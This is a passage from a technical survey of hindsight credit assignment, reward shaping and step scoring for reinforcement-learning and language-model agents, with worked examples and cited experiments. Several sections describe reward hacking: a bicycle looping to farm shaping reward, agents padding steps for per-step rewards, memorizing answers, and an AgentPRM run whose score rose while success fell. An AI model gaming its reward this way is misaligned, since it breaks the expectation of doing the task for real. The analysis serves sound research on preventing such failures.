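F(s, a, z) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, zₜ = z ]

Averaging F over the futures that follow a given state and action gives Q(s, a), whatever z contains. An exact F therefore gives the correct policy gradient even if z reveals the action, because F already takes the action as input. Using F's value as a baseline instead would remove all credit for the action.

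This freedom from bias doesn't guarantee less noise. If z includes every future reward, F is the return, and the method becomes an ordinary policy gradient. If z is empty, F is Q. Most useful choices lie in between. Mokeddem and colleagues got mixed results in their tests and say it remains unclear why future features help when they do.

### Future states that are too detailed

A leaked action causes a different problem in methods that multiply rewards by the hindsight ratio. If the later state is a complete transcript, h is 1 for the action taken, so the ratio is 1/π whether or not the action helped. Suppose an agent begins 10% of its attempts with a polite greeting that has no effect on the task. The greeting's ratio should always be 1, but it is 10 in the attempts that contain the greeting and 0 in the rest, which is correct only on average. For a reply of 100 tokens that each had a probability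 of 0.5, the ratio would be about 10³⁰.

Taking the logarithm makes the numbers manageable but creates a bias. The action taken gets a score of −log π, which measures only how unlikely the policy was to choose it. If this score weights a policy-gradient update, the average update is exactly the gradient of the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The agent would learn to act more randomly, whether or not that helped with the task.

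Meulemans and colleagues prove that state-conditioned credit is identical to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method with no baseline, when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. They argue that the problem is more general, because the agent needs detailed states to choose well, and with enough detail almost every action leads to a slightly different state. The method then credits actions for reaching one precise state, although the agent could have earned the same reward in many others.

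In one example, an agent can pick up a key, then collects apples for some time, and finally needs the key to open a door and reach a treasure. Throughout the apple phase, the state shows whether the agent has the key. State-conditioned credit therefore falsely links every apple to the decision about the key, which obscures that decision's one real link, to the treasure.

Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis or COCOA, conditions on the reward, or on learned features of the object that produced it. The contribution of an action a in state s to an outcome u is

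w(s, a, u) = h(a|s, u) / π(a|s) − 1

which is zero when the action made no difference to the chance of reaching u. With exact ratios, the policy gradient is unbiased as long as u contains everything about the later situation that helps to predict the reward. For tasks with a single decision and a single final reward, Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the variance never rises when u contains less information about earlier actions. Conditioning on the reward itself gives the lowest variance in this family, and REINFORCE sets the upper limit.

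Rewards can identify actions too. Meulemans and colleagues note that the problem returns if every state has its own reward value. A small penalty for each token would cause this in a language-model agent, because almost every attempt would end with a different reward. They suggest treating the reward as noisy, so that neighboring values share credit. The opposite difficulty arises when an apple and the treasure are worth the same amount. They can't be distinguished by reward alone, which is the reason for using features of the object.

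Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) found another source of noise in COCOA in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*. COCOA applies the ratio only to later rewards and credits the immediate reward in full to the action taken. If immediate rewards are random, this term can dominate the update, even with a perfect h. Their version applies the ratio to the immediate reward too. They prove that its variance is no higher than COCOA's in one-step tasks and in tasks with a reward only at the end, but it can be higher in other tasks.

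### Paying to look at a coin

Chance can bias the score even when the score contains no hint of the action. Suppose someone has tossed a coin and the agent must call it. A correct call is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The agent can either guess or look at the coin first, which reduces its reward by 0.1 but ensures a correct call. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average, and looking is worth 0.9.

A scorer that has seen the coin land heads gives 1 for calling heads, 0 for calling tails, and 0.9 for looking. It therefore scores a lucky guess above looking, which appears to waste 0.1.

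These scores do no harm if training averages them. Over many tosses, a guess averages 0.5 and looking averages 0.9. The scorer can also subtract the best result that was possible given the coin, which is always 1. The averages then become −0.5 and −0.1, so looking still scores higher. Theorem 2 allows this baseline because the way the coin landed is independent of the agent's choice.

The bias appears when the scorer assumes the agent will act on information it doesn't have. Suppose the scorer rates the first decision, whether to guess or look, by the best result that could follow it. Whichever side the coin shows, an agent that guesses could call that side and get a reward of 1. Guessing therefore scores 1 on every toss and looking scores 0.9, so no amount of data corrects the ranking.

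The general result is an inequality between the mean of a maximum and the maximum of a mean. If X is something the scorer knows and the agent doesn't, and f(a, X) is the value of action a given X, then

E[ maxₐ f(a, X) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ f(a, X) ]

For any particular value of X, the best action is at least as good as any action fixed in advance. This remains true after averaging over X, even for the fixed action that is best on average. In the coin example, making the best call for each result averages 1, while the best fixed call averages 0.5. Knowing the result before calling is therefore worth 0.5, and looking provides that knowledge while reducing the reward by 0.1. A scorer that uses the average of 1 assumes the agent already has this knowledge, so looking seems pointless.

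Language-model agents have to decide whether to run a test, open a file before editing it or ask the user a question. A scorer with the full transcript can see that the test passed and conclude that the agent should have skipped it. But whether the test was worth running depends on how likely it was to fail, given what the agent knew at the time.

### Asking for a high return

The coin also causes return-conditioned policies to fail. Researchers build these policies by training a model to predict the agent's action from the state and the return that followed, then selecting the actions it predicts when given a high return. The model learns the hindsight distribution h(a|s, G), which is used directly as the policy.

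Suppose half the training attempts are guesses and half are looks. Every attempt with a return of 1 is a correct guess, since looking never yields more than 0.9. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore always guesses, and it earns 0.5 on average. If asked for 0.9, it always looks and gets 0.9. The error in the first case comes from the selection for luck that Russo describes, because copying a lucky guess doesn't make the next guess correct. More data wouldn't remove this error, since h is already exact.

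This is consistent with Russo's proof that imitating successful attempts never lowers the success rate, because the proof concerns the probability of whatever event counts as success. In this example, success means a return of exactly 1. The probability of that return rises from 0.25 in the training attempts to 0.5 for the model, while the average return falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

### Scores that averaging does not correct

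The update in an ordinary policy gradient is linear in the return, so errors from luck cancel over many attempts. They no longer cancel if something changes the individual scores unevenly before the update.

A threshold is one such change. Suppose a scorer labels a decision good if it gave the best possible result given the coin, and bad otherwise. Half of all guesses are good, and looking never is. Training on these labels teaches the agent to guess. With a different rule, under which a decision is good if the return exceeds 0.5, looking is always good and guessing is good half the time. The ranking of the two actions now depends on where someone placed the threshold. (A threshold that defines the task, such as whether the code passes its tests, is different, because the probability of passing is then what the agent should maximize.)

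Clipping, which replaces scores outside a range with the nearest permitted value, can be harder to notice. Suppose the policy looks 90% of the time, so V is 0.86, and each weight is the return minus V. Looking gets +0.04. A guess gets +0.14 if it is right and −0.86 if it is wrong, an average of −0.36. If the training method replaces negative weights with 0, guesses average +0.07 and score higher than looking. The policy then drifts towards guessing until it looks only 75% of the time, where both actions average +0.1. It stays there, with an average return of 0.8 instead of the 0.9 it would get by always looking.

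Copying the best action in hindsight goes wrong for the same reason. That action is always to call whichever side came up, so looking at the coin never appears in the training data. An agent that imitates these choices without seeing the coin will call each side half the time.

### When the scorer has the answer

The correct answer to a question is the same in every attempt, unlike the result of a coin toss, but it can be just as uncertain to the agent. Suppose an agent can't tell which of ten possible answers to a type of problem is right unless it works through the solution, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Guessing succeeds on one question in ten, for an average reward of 0.1. Working through the solution earns 0.9 after that reduction.

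A scorer with the answer key can tell that writing the correct answer immediately would earn a reward of 1. This is true for that question, and repeated attempts at it would only confirm it. The mistake appears only across questions that look alike to the agent but have different answers. If the scorer always prefers the correct answer without the work, the agent may memorize the answers to its training questions. Only the habit of answering without doing the work would then carry over to new questions.

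Plain rewards don't have this bias, as long as training covers many questions, because wrong guesses on the other nine get no reward. When a scorer proposes the right answer for each question, there are no wrong guesses to lower the average. It is much safer to use the answer key to check whether the agent's final answer is correct, or to estimate how often the agent succeeds when it continues from a given step. In both cases, the agent still has to find the answer with the information it has.

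## How hindsight credit differs from reward shaping

Reward shaping also gives an agent extra feedback at every step. In its best-known form, the extra rewards provably leave the best policies unchanged, even if the designer chose them badly. Hindsight scores can be written in almost the same form, but the proof doesn't cover most of them because it assumes that the extra reward does not depend on what the agent does next.

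### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lacked a particular form. In an example from Klassen's 2016 lecture of the same title, a bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every move gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 from each round trip and can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) saw similar behavior when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 meters.

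Ng and colleagues' solution is to assign a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and to add its change as a reward:

Fₜ = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

If the bicycle's positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses 3. The total reward for a round trip is -2, as it was without shaping. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. No other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment, although some do under further assumptions.

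The proof relies on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Adding up the shaped rewards from step t to the end gives

G′ₜ = Gₜ + [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + [Φ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + … + [Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_last)]

where s_last is the state before the final action. Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except the first and the last. If the potential of the final state is zero, this leaves

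G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

The potential therefore acts as a baseline. It lowers Q and V by the same amount, which leaves the advantage unchanged. As Klassen notes, this is true for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, as Grześ showed in 2017. Suppose the potential is 0.1 for each file that a coding agent has opened. If it isn't reset to zero, an agent that opens twenty files and then fails keeps an extra reward of 2, which is twice the reward for success. Resetting the potential subtracts the 2 at the last step.

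In the two-action task, the natural potential is V, which is 0.5 before the choice, 0.8 after a and 0.2 after b. Choosing a earns +0.3 immediately, followed by +0.2 for a success or −0.8 for a failure. The totals are +0.5 and −0.5, the same weights that subtracting V gives. Shaping helps more when the algorithm discounts or ignores later rewards. An algorithm that uses only the first shaped reward gets +0.3 for a and −0.3 for b, with no noise from luck. But the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, because an error in the potential no longer cancels.

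Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q estimates come from the potential. This also explains why a bad potential does no lasting harm, since it acts as a first guess that experience can correct. The result does not establish how long the correction takes. In theory, adding a constant to the potential should not matter, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites deep-learning experiments in which doing so measurably changed the results.

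### Potentials that depend on the future

A scorer that computes the potential after the attempt has ended can set the potential of every state to the reward-to-go that the agent actually got. Then G′ₜ = Gₜ − Gₜ = 0, as with a baseline equal to the return.

A potential that looks only one state ahead is enough to remove the credit for a choice. In the two-action task, let the potential before the choice be the value of the state the agent is about to enter. Like a baseline that reveals the action, it subtracts 0.8 after a and 0.2 after b:

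| Action and result | Share of attempts | Reward minus potential |
|---|---|---|
| a, success | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| a, failure | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| b, success | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| b, failure | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Both actions average zero, so the updates don't favor the better action, but their variance is still 0.04, the same as with V as the baseline. If an overconfident scorer assigns 0.9 before a and 0.1 before b, the averages become −0.1 for a and +0.1 for b, and training favors b, the worse action.

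The theorem doesn't prevent this because it requires one potential per state. Here the same state has two potentials, and which one applies depends on the action. (If the extra information is independent of the action, as the difficulty of the task was in the earlier example, the average credit stays correct.)

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) observe in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that any series of rewards can be written as changes in a potential if the potential may depend on the future. If Uₜ is the sum of the extra rewards from step t onwards, then each extra reward equals Uₜ − Uₜ₊₁, so −U serves as the potential, and it ends at zero. The rewards that sent the bicycle back and forth can also be written this way, so the form alone does not guarantee that extra rewards preserve the optimal policy.

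Forbes and colleagues use the observation to make exploration bonuses safe. The agent receives each bonus as usual, and the last step deducts the total. From any step onwards, the later bonuses and their deductions cancel, leaving only the deductions for earlier bonuses, which act as a baseline that depends only on the past. The proof assumes that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes afterwards, which excludes most hindsight scores. Suppose a judge reads the finished attempt and gives its opening step a bonus of 1 if the agent later succeeded. The deduction at the end then cancels the reward for success, so the choice between a and b gets no credit.

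Bahrpeyma describes Devlin and Kudenko's (2012) extension of the theorem, which allows the potential to change at each step during training, as long as its value is known when the agent reaches the state. The cancellation fails if someone later recomputes only one of the two potentials in a stored reward. If a step was stored with potentials of 0.5 before and 0.8 after, and an update changes the 0.8 to 0.9 in this reward alone, the next step still subtracts 0.8, so the attempt's total reward is 0.1 too high.

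*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a remedy for potentials that depend on the action, in which the agent adds the potential back before comparing actions. In the two-action task, the look-ahead potential lowers both Q-values to 0, and adding it back restores 0.8 and 0.2. This works when the agent can calculate each action's potential in advance, which it can't do if the potential depends on how the attempt ends.

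### Moving the final reward to earlier steps

Return redistribution divides the reward an attempt earned among its steps without adding to the total. The best-known method, RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019), trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final return from the states and actions so far. Each step's reward is the change in this prediction, and a correction at the end makes the rewards sum to the actual return.

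If RUDDER's predictions are accurate in the two-action task, they start at 0.5 and move to 0.8 or 0.2 after the choice. The choice therefore earns +0.3 or −0.3, and the final step earns the result minus the last prediction. Apart from the constant 0.5 at the start, these rewards match those from shaping with V. Prediction errors also have the same effect as errors in V. From any step onwards, the redistributed rewards add up to the return minus the prediction made before that step, so a poor prediction only acts as a poor baseline. RUDDER needs finished attempts to train its network, but the network scores each step using only the attempt up to that point.

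*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the reward among tokens using the reward model's attention weights. The model gives the finished text one score, and its attention mechanism gives each token a weight. The weights add up to 1, and each token receives the fraction of the score equal to its weight. The fifth token's share can depend on the hundredth token, because the model computes the weights after processing the whole text.

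Bahrpeyma classes this method as redistribution, not shaping, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not automatically cover it. A redistribution method needs a separate proof, which Bahrpeyma credits to Chan and colleagues. Redistribution can be safe in principle because each attempt keeps its total reward, so the policy with the highest average total stays the same.

The training algorithm may still fail to find that policy. Most policy-gradient methods weight an action by its reward-to-go, which leaves out earlier rewards because an action normally can't affect them. Suppose the agent opens a web page in every attempt and then chooses between a and b. If the scorer moves the whole reward to the opening step, the choice has a reward-to-go of 0 whether the agent succeeds or fails, so the agent gets no credit for choosing a.

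Moving only part of the reward to an earlier step can reverse which choice gets more credit. Suppose the scorer moves 80% of the reward to the opening step in attempts with a and none of it in attempts with b. Attempts with a succeed 80% of the time, but only 20% of their reward remains after the opening step, so the choice of a has an average reward-to-go of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Attempts with b succeed 20% of the time and keep all of their reward after that step, so the choice of b has an average of 0.2. The agent learns to prefer b, although a succeeds four times as often and no attempt's total reward has changed.

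Counting the earlier rewards again would correct the update, but it would also cancel the redistribution, because every step would have the attempt's total as its weight, as before. RUDDER avoids this problem because it never assigns reward for an action before the agent takes it. Moving a reward to a later step is also harmless, since the reward still counts toward the reward-to-go of the action that earned it.

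### Scores as rewards and scores as weights

A step score can be used as a reward or added to the advantage. When used as a reward, it also affects earlier actions, because their reward-to-go includes it, whereas adding it to the advantage affects only the action at its own step. Bahrpeyma uses the term "shaping" only for the first, because the second leaves the reward unchanged.

The same numbers can have quite different effects as hindsight credits and as shaping rewards. Zhu and colleagues give each step the change in the logarithm of the success probability, which is +0.47 for a and −0.92 for b. They standardize each credit and add it to the GRPO advantage of that step alone, so a receives more credit than b. These changes resemble potential-based shaping, but if Zhu and colleagues used them as rewards and set the final potential to zero, later changes would cancel the difference between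 a and b. The choice would get an extra 0.69 whichever action the agent took, so the credits would make no difference to the average update.

Errors in hindsight scores don't cancel, so they can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose actions a and b have true advantages of +0.3 and −0.3, and a scorer mistakenly adds −0.5 to a and +0.5 to b. The totals are −0.2 and +0.2, so the agent learns to choose b. If the same errors came from changes in a fixed potential, later steps would cancel them, and they would add only noise, which can slow learning.

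In other cases, it is safer to add the scores to the advantage than to the reward. If a scorer gives every step 0.1 and its scores are used as rewards, an attempt of forty steps earns an extra 4, so the agent has a reason to waste time. The same constant added to the advantage acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected policy gradient.

Some methods multiply the advantage by a score instead of adding to it. If the factor is always positive, the result of the attempt still determines the sign of the advantage, which limits how much the score can harm or help training. For example, using the hindsight ratio for success as the factor reduces the weight of a lucky success after b from +0.5 to +0.2, but training still makes b more likely after that attempt. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the advantages are all zero, so multiplying them has no effect.

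### Step scores that look forward

Much of the recent work on step scores for language-model agents uses prefix scores, which are predictions of what will happen after a step. A hindsight scorer instead uses the record of what happened.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) introduces AgentPRM, a process reward model that estimates Q. The agent attempts each task several times. For each state and action, the method averages the returns of the attempts that passed through that pair, and a language model learns to predict this average from the conversation so far and the proposed reply. The agent then trains on pairs of replies to the same state, learning to prefer the one with the higher score. Because both replies start from the same state, any baseline for that state cancels when they are compared. Adding up Q values as rewards would be a mistake, because ten steps at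 0.8 would earn 8 and the agent would gain by staying in promising states without finishing the task.

Choudhury tested AgentPRM on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Three rounds of training raised the success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters from 64.9% to 88.1%. Sampling 16 replies at each turn and using the highest-scoring one raised it to 91.0%. But optimizing the scores for too long can reduce success. In one run, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the average score kept rising, so a model can exploit a scorer even when the scorer has no information about what happens after the action.

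A second method with the same name comes from Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*. They argue that an agent's actions are hard to label as correct or incorrect, since a wrong click may cost only one press of the back button. Their model learns to predict both Q and its change from one step to the next. In a task with fixed transitions and a single reward at the end, the value of a state equals the Q of the action that led to it, so

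A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

RUDDER uses this same difference as a reward. Xi and colleagues also use the scores in a beam search, which tries several actions at each step and continues only from the best ones. On WebShop, a simulated online store, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 76.0 when the search kept 8 branches and tried 8 actions from each, compared with 54.5 for a baseline that scores only value. On BabyAI, a navigation game, the gap was less than one point. The search requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, and Choudhury considers it impractical for agents whose actions have uncertain effects.

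Reward models for chatbots can also score prefixes, but they normally learn to score only complete responses, and their outputs at earlier tokens are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the output at each token to predict the final score from the text so far. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers contains 10 instead of 8, the prediction drops sharply at that number and partly recovers as correct ones follow. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the training raised the accuracy of choosing the better of two responses, given only the first half of each, from 60.1% to 88.9%. Nikulkov found that the outputs only approximate the true average final scores over possible continuations, and points out that those averages depend on which policy writes the rest.

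The changes between tokens add up to the final score, just as the shares in attention-based redistribution do. On a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's model scored 44.9 out of 100 and the attention-based method scored 24.7. This suggests that the tokens a reward model attends to are often not the ones that changed the outcome, although differences in training data may explain some of the gap. A much larger process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3.

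*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) needs no separate scorer. It scores an action by the log of a ratio: the action's probability under a policy trained with reinforcement learning, divided by its probability under a reference policy. In theory, this score equals the optimal policy's advantage exactly if the trained policy is optimal, and only approximates it otherwise. The formula resembles the log hindsight ratio, but the probability in its numerator comes from a trained policy that sees only the prefix, rather than from a distribution that depends on how the attempt ended.

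*VeriGate* is easy to mistake for a hindsight method, because it uses later steps. A process reward model scores each step from its prefix, and the credit for step j is the sum of the scores from j to the end, much as in the process-supervised version of GRPO:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_end

This is an ordinary reward-to-go with step scores as rewards. No score depends on anything that happened after its step. *VeriGate* uses the sums only when all the attempts in a group fail and GRPO would have no signal. Such groups are common. Before training, the smaller of the two models it tests had no successes on 45.6% of the problems in one mathematics dataset and 82.9% in a harder one. When a group contains both successes and failures, the method is identical to GRPO.

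The sums grow with the number of steps, which is a weakness. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of an eight-step solution gets 4, while the first step of a four-step solution gets 2. *VeriGate* proves that its advantages stay the same if all the sums in a group shift by a constant. That result doesn't cover adding a constant to every step score, which raises the sums of longer solutions more. Rewarding each step by the change in score, as potential-based shaping does, would avoid this dependence on length.

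### Scoring before the future exists

Hindsight scoring doesn't require old or relabeled data. It can be fully on-policy, meaning that it trains only on attempts the current policy has just made. The agent attempts the task, the scorer reads the finished attempt, and the update immediately uses the attempt and its score. Fresh data doesn't prevent information leakage, though, because leakage depends on the scorer's input, not on where the attempts came from.

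The scorer's input also determines when a score is available. Choosing among 16 possible replies, or among the branches of a search, requires a score before the agent acts. Li and colleagues point out that a score based on the prefix suits this use. A scorer that reads the whole attempt can help choose among finished attempts, but by then the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

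One way to avoid this is to train a prefix model to predict the hindsight scores. The model has no access to later steps, so it learns the average score for each state and action. Trained on the return-conditioned weights in the two-action task, it predicts the correct +0.3 and −0.3. But it also reproduces any bias that remains after averaging. For example, if a judge marks every passed test as unnecessary, a model trained on its scores would discourage the agent from running tests.

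The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Input for scoring a step | Guarantee | Usable while the agent acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping (Ng and colleagues) | The states before and after the step | Same optimal policies for any fixed potential that ends at zero | Yes |
| RUDDER | The prefix | Same total reward, and prediction errors act as a baseline | Yes |
| Attention-based redistribution (Chan and colleagues) | The finished text | Same total reward, but an action's reward-to-go can lose its credit | No |
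| AgentPRM (Choudhury) | The prefix | Correct only if the estimate of Q is accurate | Yes |
| AgentPRM (Xi and colleagues) | The prefix | Correct only if the estimate of Q is accurate and transitions are fixed | Yes |
| Reward model as value function (Nikulkov) | The text so far | Predicts the average final score, approximately | Yes |
| *VeriGate* | The prefix for each score, then a sum over later steps | Identical to GRPO when results differ, none when all attempts fail | The scores are, the sums are not |
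| Return-conditioned credit (*Hindsight Credit Assignment*) | The state, action and return | Correct on average if h is exact and every return is possible after the action | No |
| GraphHCA (Zhu and colleagues) | Success rates of states in a finished group of attempts | Exact ratio under fixed transitions if the success probabilities are exact | Only in states the group has visited |
| Language model that reads the transcript | The whole attempt | None | No |

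## Experiments in small test environments

In a task with only a few states and actions, researchers can calculate the true advantage of every action and compare it with the credit a method assigns. Researchers developing the hindsight ratio and its successors built many such tasks, usually designing each one around a single known difficulty.

### Three diagnostic tasks

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* introduced three tasks and used them to compare state-conditioned and return-conditioned credit with an ordinary policy gradient that uses a learned value function V. The agent learned the hindsight distribution h and the policy at the same time. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

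Shortcut is a chain of states, five in the main test. In each state, one action jumps straight to the end and the other moves one state along. Each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the end gives 1, so the agent should jump immediately. A policy that rarely jumps has few jumps to learn this from. State-conditioned credit can also learn from attempts that took the long way, because they reached a state that jumping would have made more likely. It shifted the policy towards the jump faster than the ordinary method did. Harutyunyan and colleagues also held the policy fixed and used both methods to estimate the jump's advantage from 1,000 attempts. When jumps were rare, the hindsight estimate was closer to the exact value than the ordinary estimate.

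In Delayed Effect, the first action decides whether the attempt ends in a reward or a penalty, but the states in between look the same either way. When those states gave random rewards with a standard deviation of 2, state-conditioned credit performed best because it ignores rewards from states that both actions reach equally often. Return-conditioned credit did about as well as the ordinary method, because the return it conditions on includes the same noise.

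Another version of this task had no noise, but the learner replaced all rewards after three steps with its estimate of V. The ordinary method failed because V is the same after either first action. State-conditioned credit succeeded, although an exact h would have contained no information about the first action at that point. An appendix attributes the success to h changing faster than the policy. If the policy favours the bad action, V in the middle states is negative and h gives that action an even higher probability than the policy does, so the action gets a penalty. This result therefore depends on an error in h and does not support the theorem.

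In the Ambiguous Bandit, the agent makes a single choice between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own state but sometimes leads to the other action's state. The two states pay random rewards with means of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a reward from the worse state beats one from the better state about 32% of the time. Both hindsight methods, state-conditioned and return-conditioned credit, learned faster than the ordinary method. When the agent could not see which state it had reached, only return-conditioned credit kept its advantage.

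One method fails when the state leaves out relevant information, and the return-conditioned method fails when the return contains a lot of irrelevant noise. The return-conditioned method also needs someone to sort returns into bins, and its results were sensitive to the number of bins. Harutyunyan and colleagues used three bins for the noisy Delayed Effect task and ten elsewhere.

Schubert made Shortcut and Delayed Effect harder and added Tabular Pong, in which the agent often needs several correct actions in a row. Because h lagged behind the policy, he tried training h on additional attempts, but attempts from a different policy could make it worse. Giving the model of h the current policy as a starting point reduced the lag. He also added irrelevant variables to the states. A version of h that ignored them always outperformed the original, but a researcher had to specify which variables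 mattered.

### Learning to recognize luck

Mesnard and colleagues tested a baseline that includes a learned summary of the future, which is penalized for containing any information about the action. In their first task, a bandit with feedback, the agent sees a number C between −10 and 10 and picks a number A from the same range. Its reward is −(C − A)² plus random noise, so it should pick A = C. Afterwards it receives a list of numbers that mixes information about C, A and the noise.

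Over six runs, more noise made the ordinary policy gradient perform much worse but hardly affected the hindsight method. The hindsight method did worse with almost no noise than with more, because its summary still contained a little information about the action. When Mesnard and colleagues lowered the weight of the independence penalty, performance fell dramatically. This is direct evidence that such leakage can stop an agent from learning, as the theory predicts.

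Their key-to-door task has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first, which earns nothing at the time, and ten apples in the second. In the third, it earns 1 for opening a door if it has the key. In the high-variance version, all the apples in an attempt are worth either 1 or 10 each. An agent that collects every apple but never takes the key has an average return of 55. If it then takes the key and opens the door once, the weights compare as follows:

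| Apples | Key and door | Return minus V | Return minus hindsight baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 each | yes | +46 | +1 |
| Worth 10 each | no | +45 | 0 |
| Worth 1 each | yes | −44 | +1 |
| Worth 1 each | no | −45 | 0 |

The key makes a difference of 1 in both columns, but in the first the apples make a much larger difference. The ordinary method, an actor-critic (a policy gradient with a learned value function), needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. The hindsight baseline needed far fewer and also beat both versions of *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, measured by the median of ten runs. To see what the summary contained, Mesnard and colleagues examined a version that used attention. It gave most weight to the moments just after the agent picked up an apple and very little to the door, so the summary captured the luck from the apples and mostly left out the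 effect of the key.

In the low-variance version every apple is worth 1, so there is little luck to remove. The ordinary actor-critic and the hindsight baseline both solved it perfectly, but both ratio methods had trouble with the apples as well as the door. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that the ratios depend too heavily on an accurate h. Leakage is another possible cause for the state-conditioned method, because its "state" was the output of a network with a memory of earlier observations, which could reveal what the agent had done.

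The last set of tasks interleaves up to six problems in attempts of 140 steps. In each problem, the agent chooses between two colored boxes in one room, passes through rooms from other problems, and then reaches a room where it learns whether the choice was right and collects any reward. Two of the problems have rewards of 80 and 100, and the other four have rewards between 2 and 10. The hindsight baseline solved all of them within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic had reliably solved only the two with large rewards. The ratio methods learned almost nothing on the four with small rewards.

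### Conditioning on states or on rewards

Meulemans and colleagues' COCOA method conditions on rewards instead of states. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a paper on delayed rewards, describes this change as reducing the false credit that comes from conditioning on states, but does not test it.

A small version of their key-and-treasure example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an agent takes the key half the time, always collects ten apples worth 1 each, and then gets a treasure worth 5 if it has the key. The true advantage of taking the key is 15 − 12.5 = 2.5. If the state always shows whether the agent has the key, the contribution h/π − 1 is +1 for every reward in attempts with the key and −1 in the others, so taking the key gets a credit of +15 or −10. If h depends on the reward instead, the apples contribute nothing, and the credit is +5 or 0.

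| Conditioning on | Credit with the key | Credit without it | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | +15 | −10 | 2.5 | 156.25 |
| Reward | +5 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Neither method is biased here, but state-conditioning has 25 times the variance. The comparison assumes an exact h. If a model estimated the probability of the key as 0.55 instead of 0.5 after each apple, the ten errors would together raise the average credit from 2.5 to 3.5, even with reward-conditioning.

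### Ratios that are hard to estimate

Velu and colleagues studied the return-conditioned ratio π/h in larger tasks. In their grid worlds, a diamond is worth 20, a fire −100 and each step −1, but the agent receives only the total at the end. They also delayed the rewards in a lunar-landing game and four simulated-robot tasks. They compared their method, Hindsight-DICE, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and with versions of PPO that used π/h directly, clipped or unclipped. Each result averages only three runs. Hindsight-DICE did better on most tasks and about as well as PPO on the Swimmer and Walker robot tasks.

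They also examined one square of the smaller grid after training, where moving left leads into fire and moving right leads to a diamond. Each ratio implies a credit of (1 − ratio) × return:

| Return and action | π/h | Credit from π/h | Ratio from Hindsight-DICE | Credit from that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69, right | 1.949 | −65 | 0.014 | +68 |
| 69, left | 0.013 | +68 | 0.015 | +68 |
| −100, right | 4.019 | +302 | 0.139 | −86 |
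| −100, left | 0.006 | −99 | 0.139 | −86 |

The direct ratios vary by a factor of more than 600. Division is probably not the only problem, because the estimate of h also looks badly wrong. An exact h, averaged over the returns that the policy gets from this square, must equal π. The model estimates h for moving left as 0.163 after a return of 69. If that were right, this return could occur in at most 1.2% of attempts, since the policy moves left only 0.2% of the time. Yet moving right tends to produce returns like 69, and the policy moves right 85% of the time. After a return of 69, the estimate gives moving right a credit of −65, which penalizes the agent for collecting the diamond.

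Hindsight-DICE gives the same move +68. In the main experiments its ratio can't exceed 1, so an action's credit never has the opposite sign to the return, just as with clipping. In this square, the credit is between 86% and 99% of the return, which is close to what a policy gradient would use with no baseline and no hindsight. The method clearly made training more stable, but it's therefore uncertain whether better credit was the reason. Credit this close to the return might also explain why Velu and colleagues could update their models of h and the returns up to 50 times less often than the policy with almost no loss in performance, even though Schubert found that lag was the main weakness.

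Velu and colleagues expect their method to struggle when every return is either 0 or 1, because there is too little variety for h to learn from. Many tasks for language-model agents have this kind of reward.

### Replaying an attempt with different actions

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, from July 2026, Li, Lee and Bareinboim set out four criteria for good credit:

- An action that did not cause the outcome gets zero.
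- An action that did cause it gets some credit.
- Credit is larger when the comparison is with a more probable baseline policy.
- For the same baseline policy, actions with larger effects get more credit.

These criteria apply to explaining a particular attempt. A training signal can violate them in single attempts and still be correct on average, as the return-conditioned formula does.

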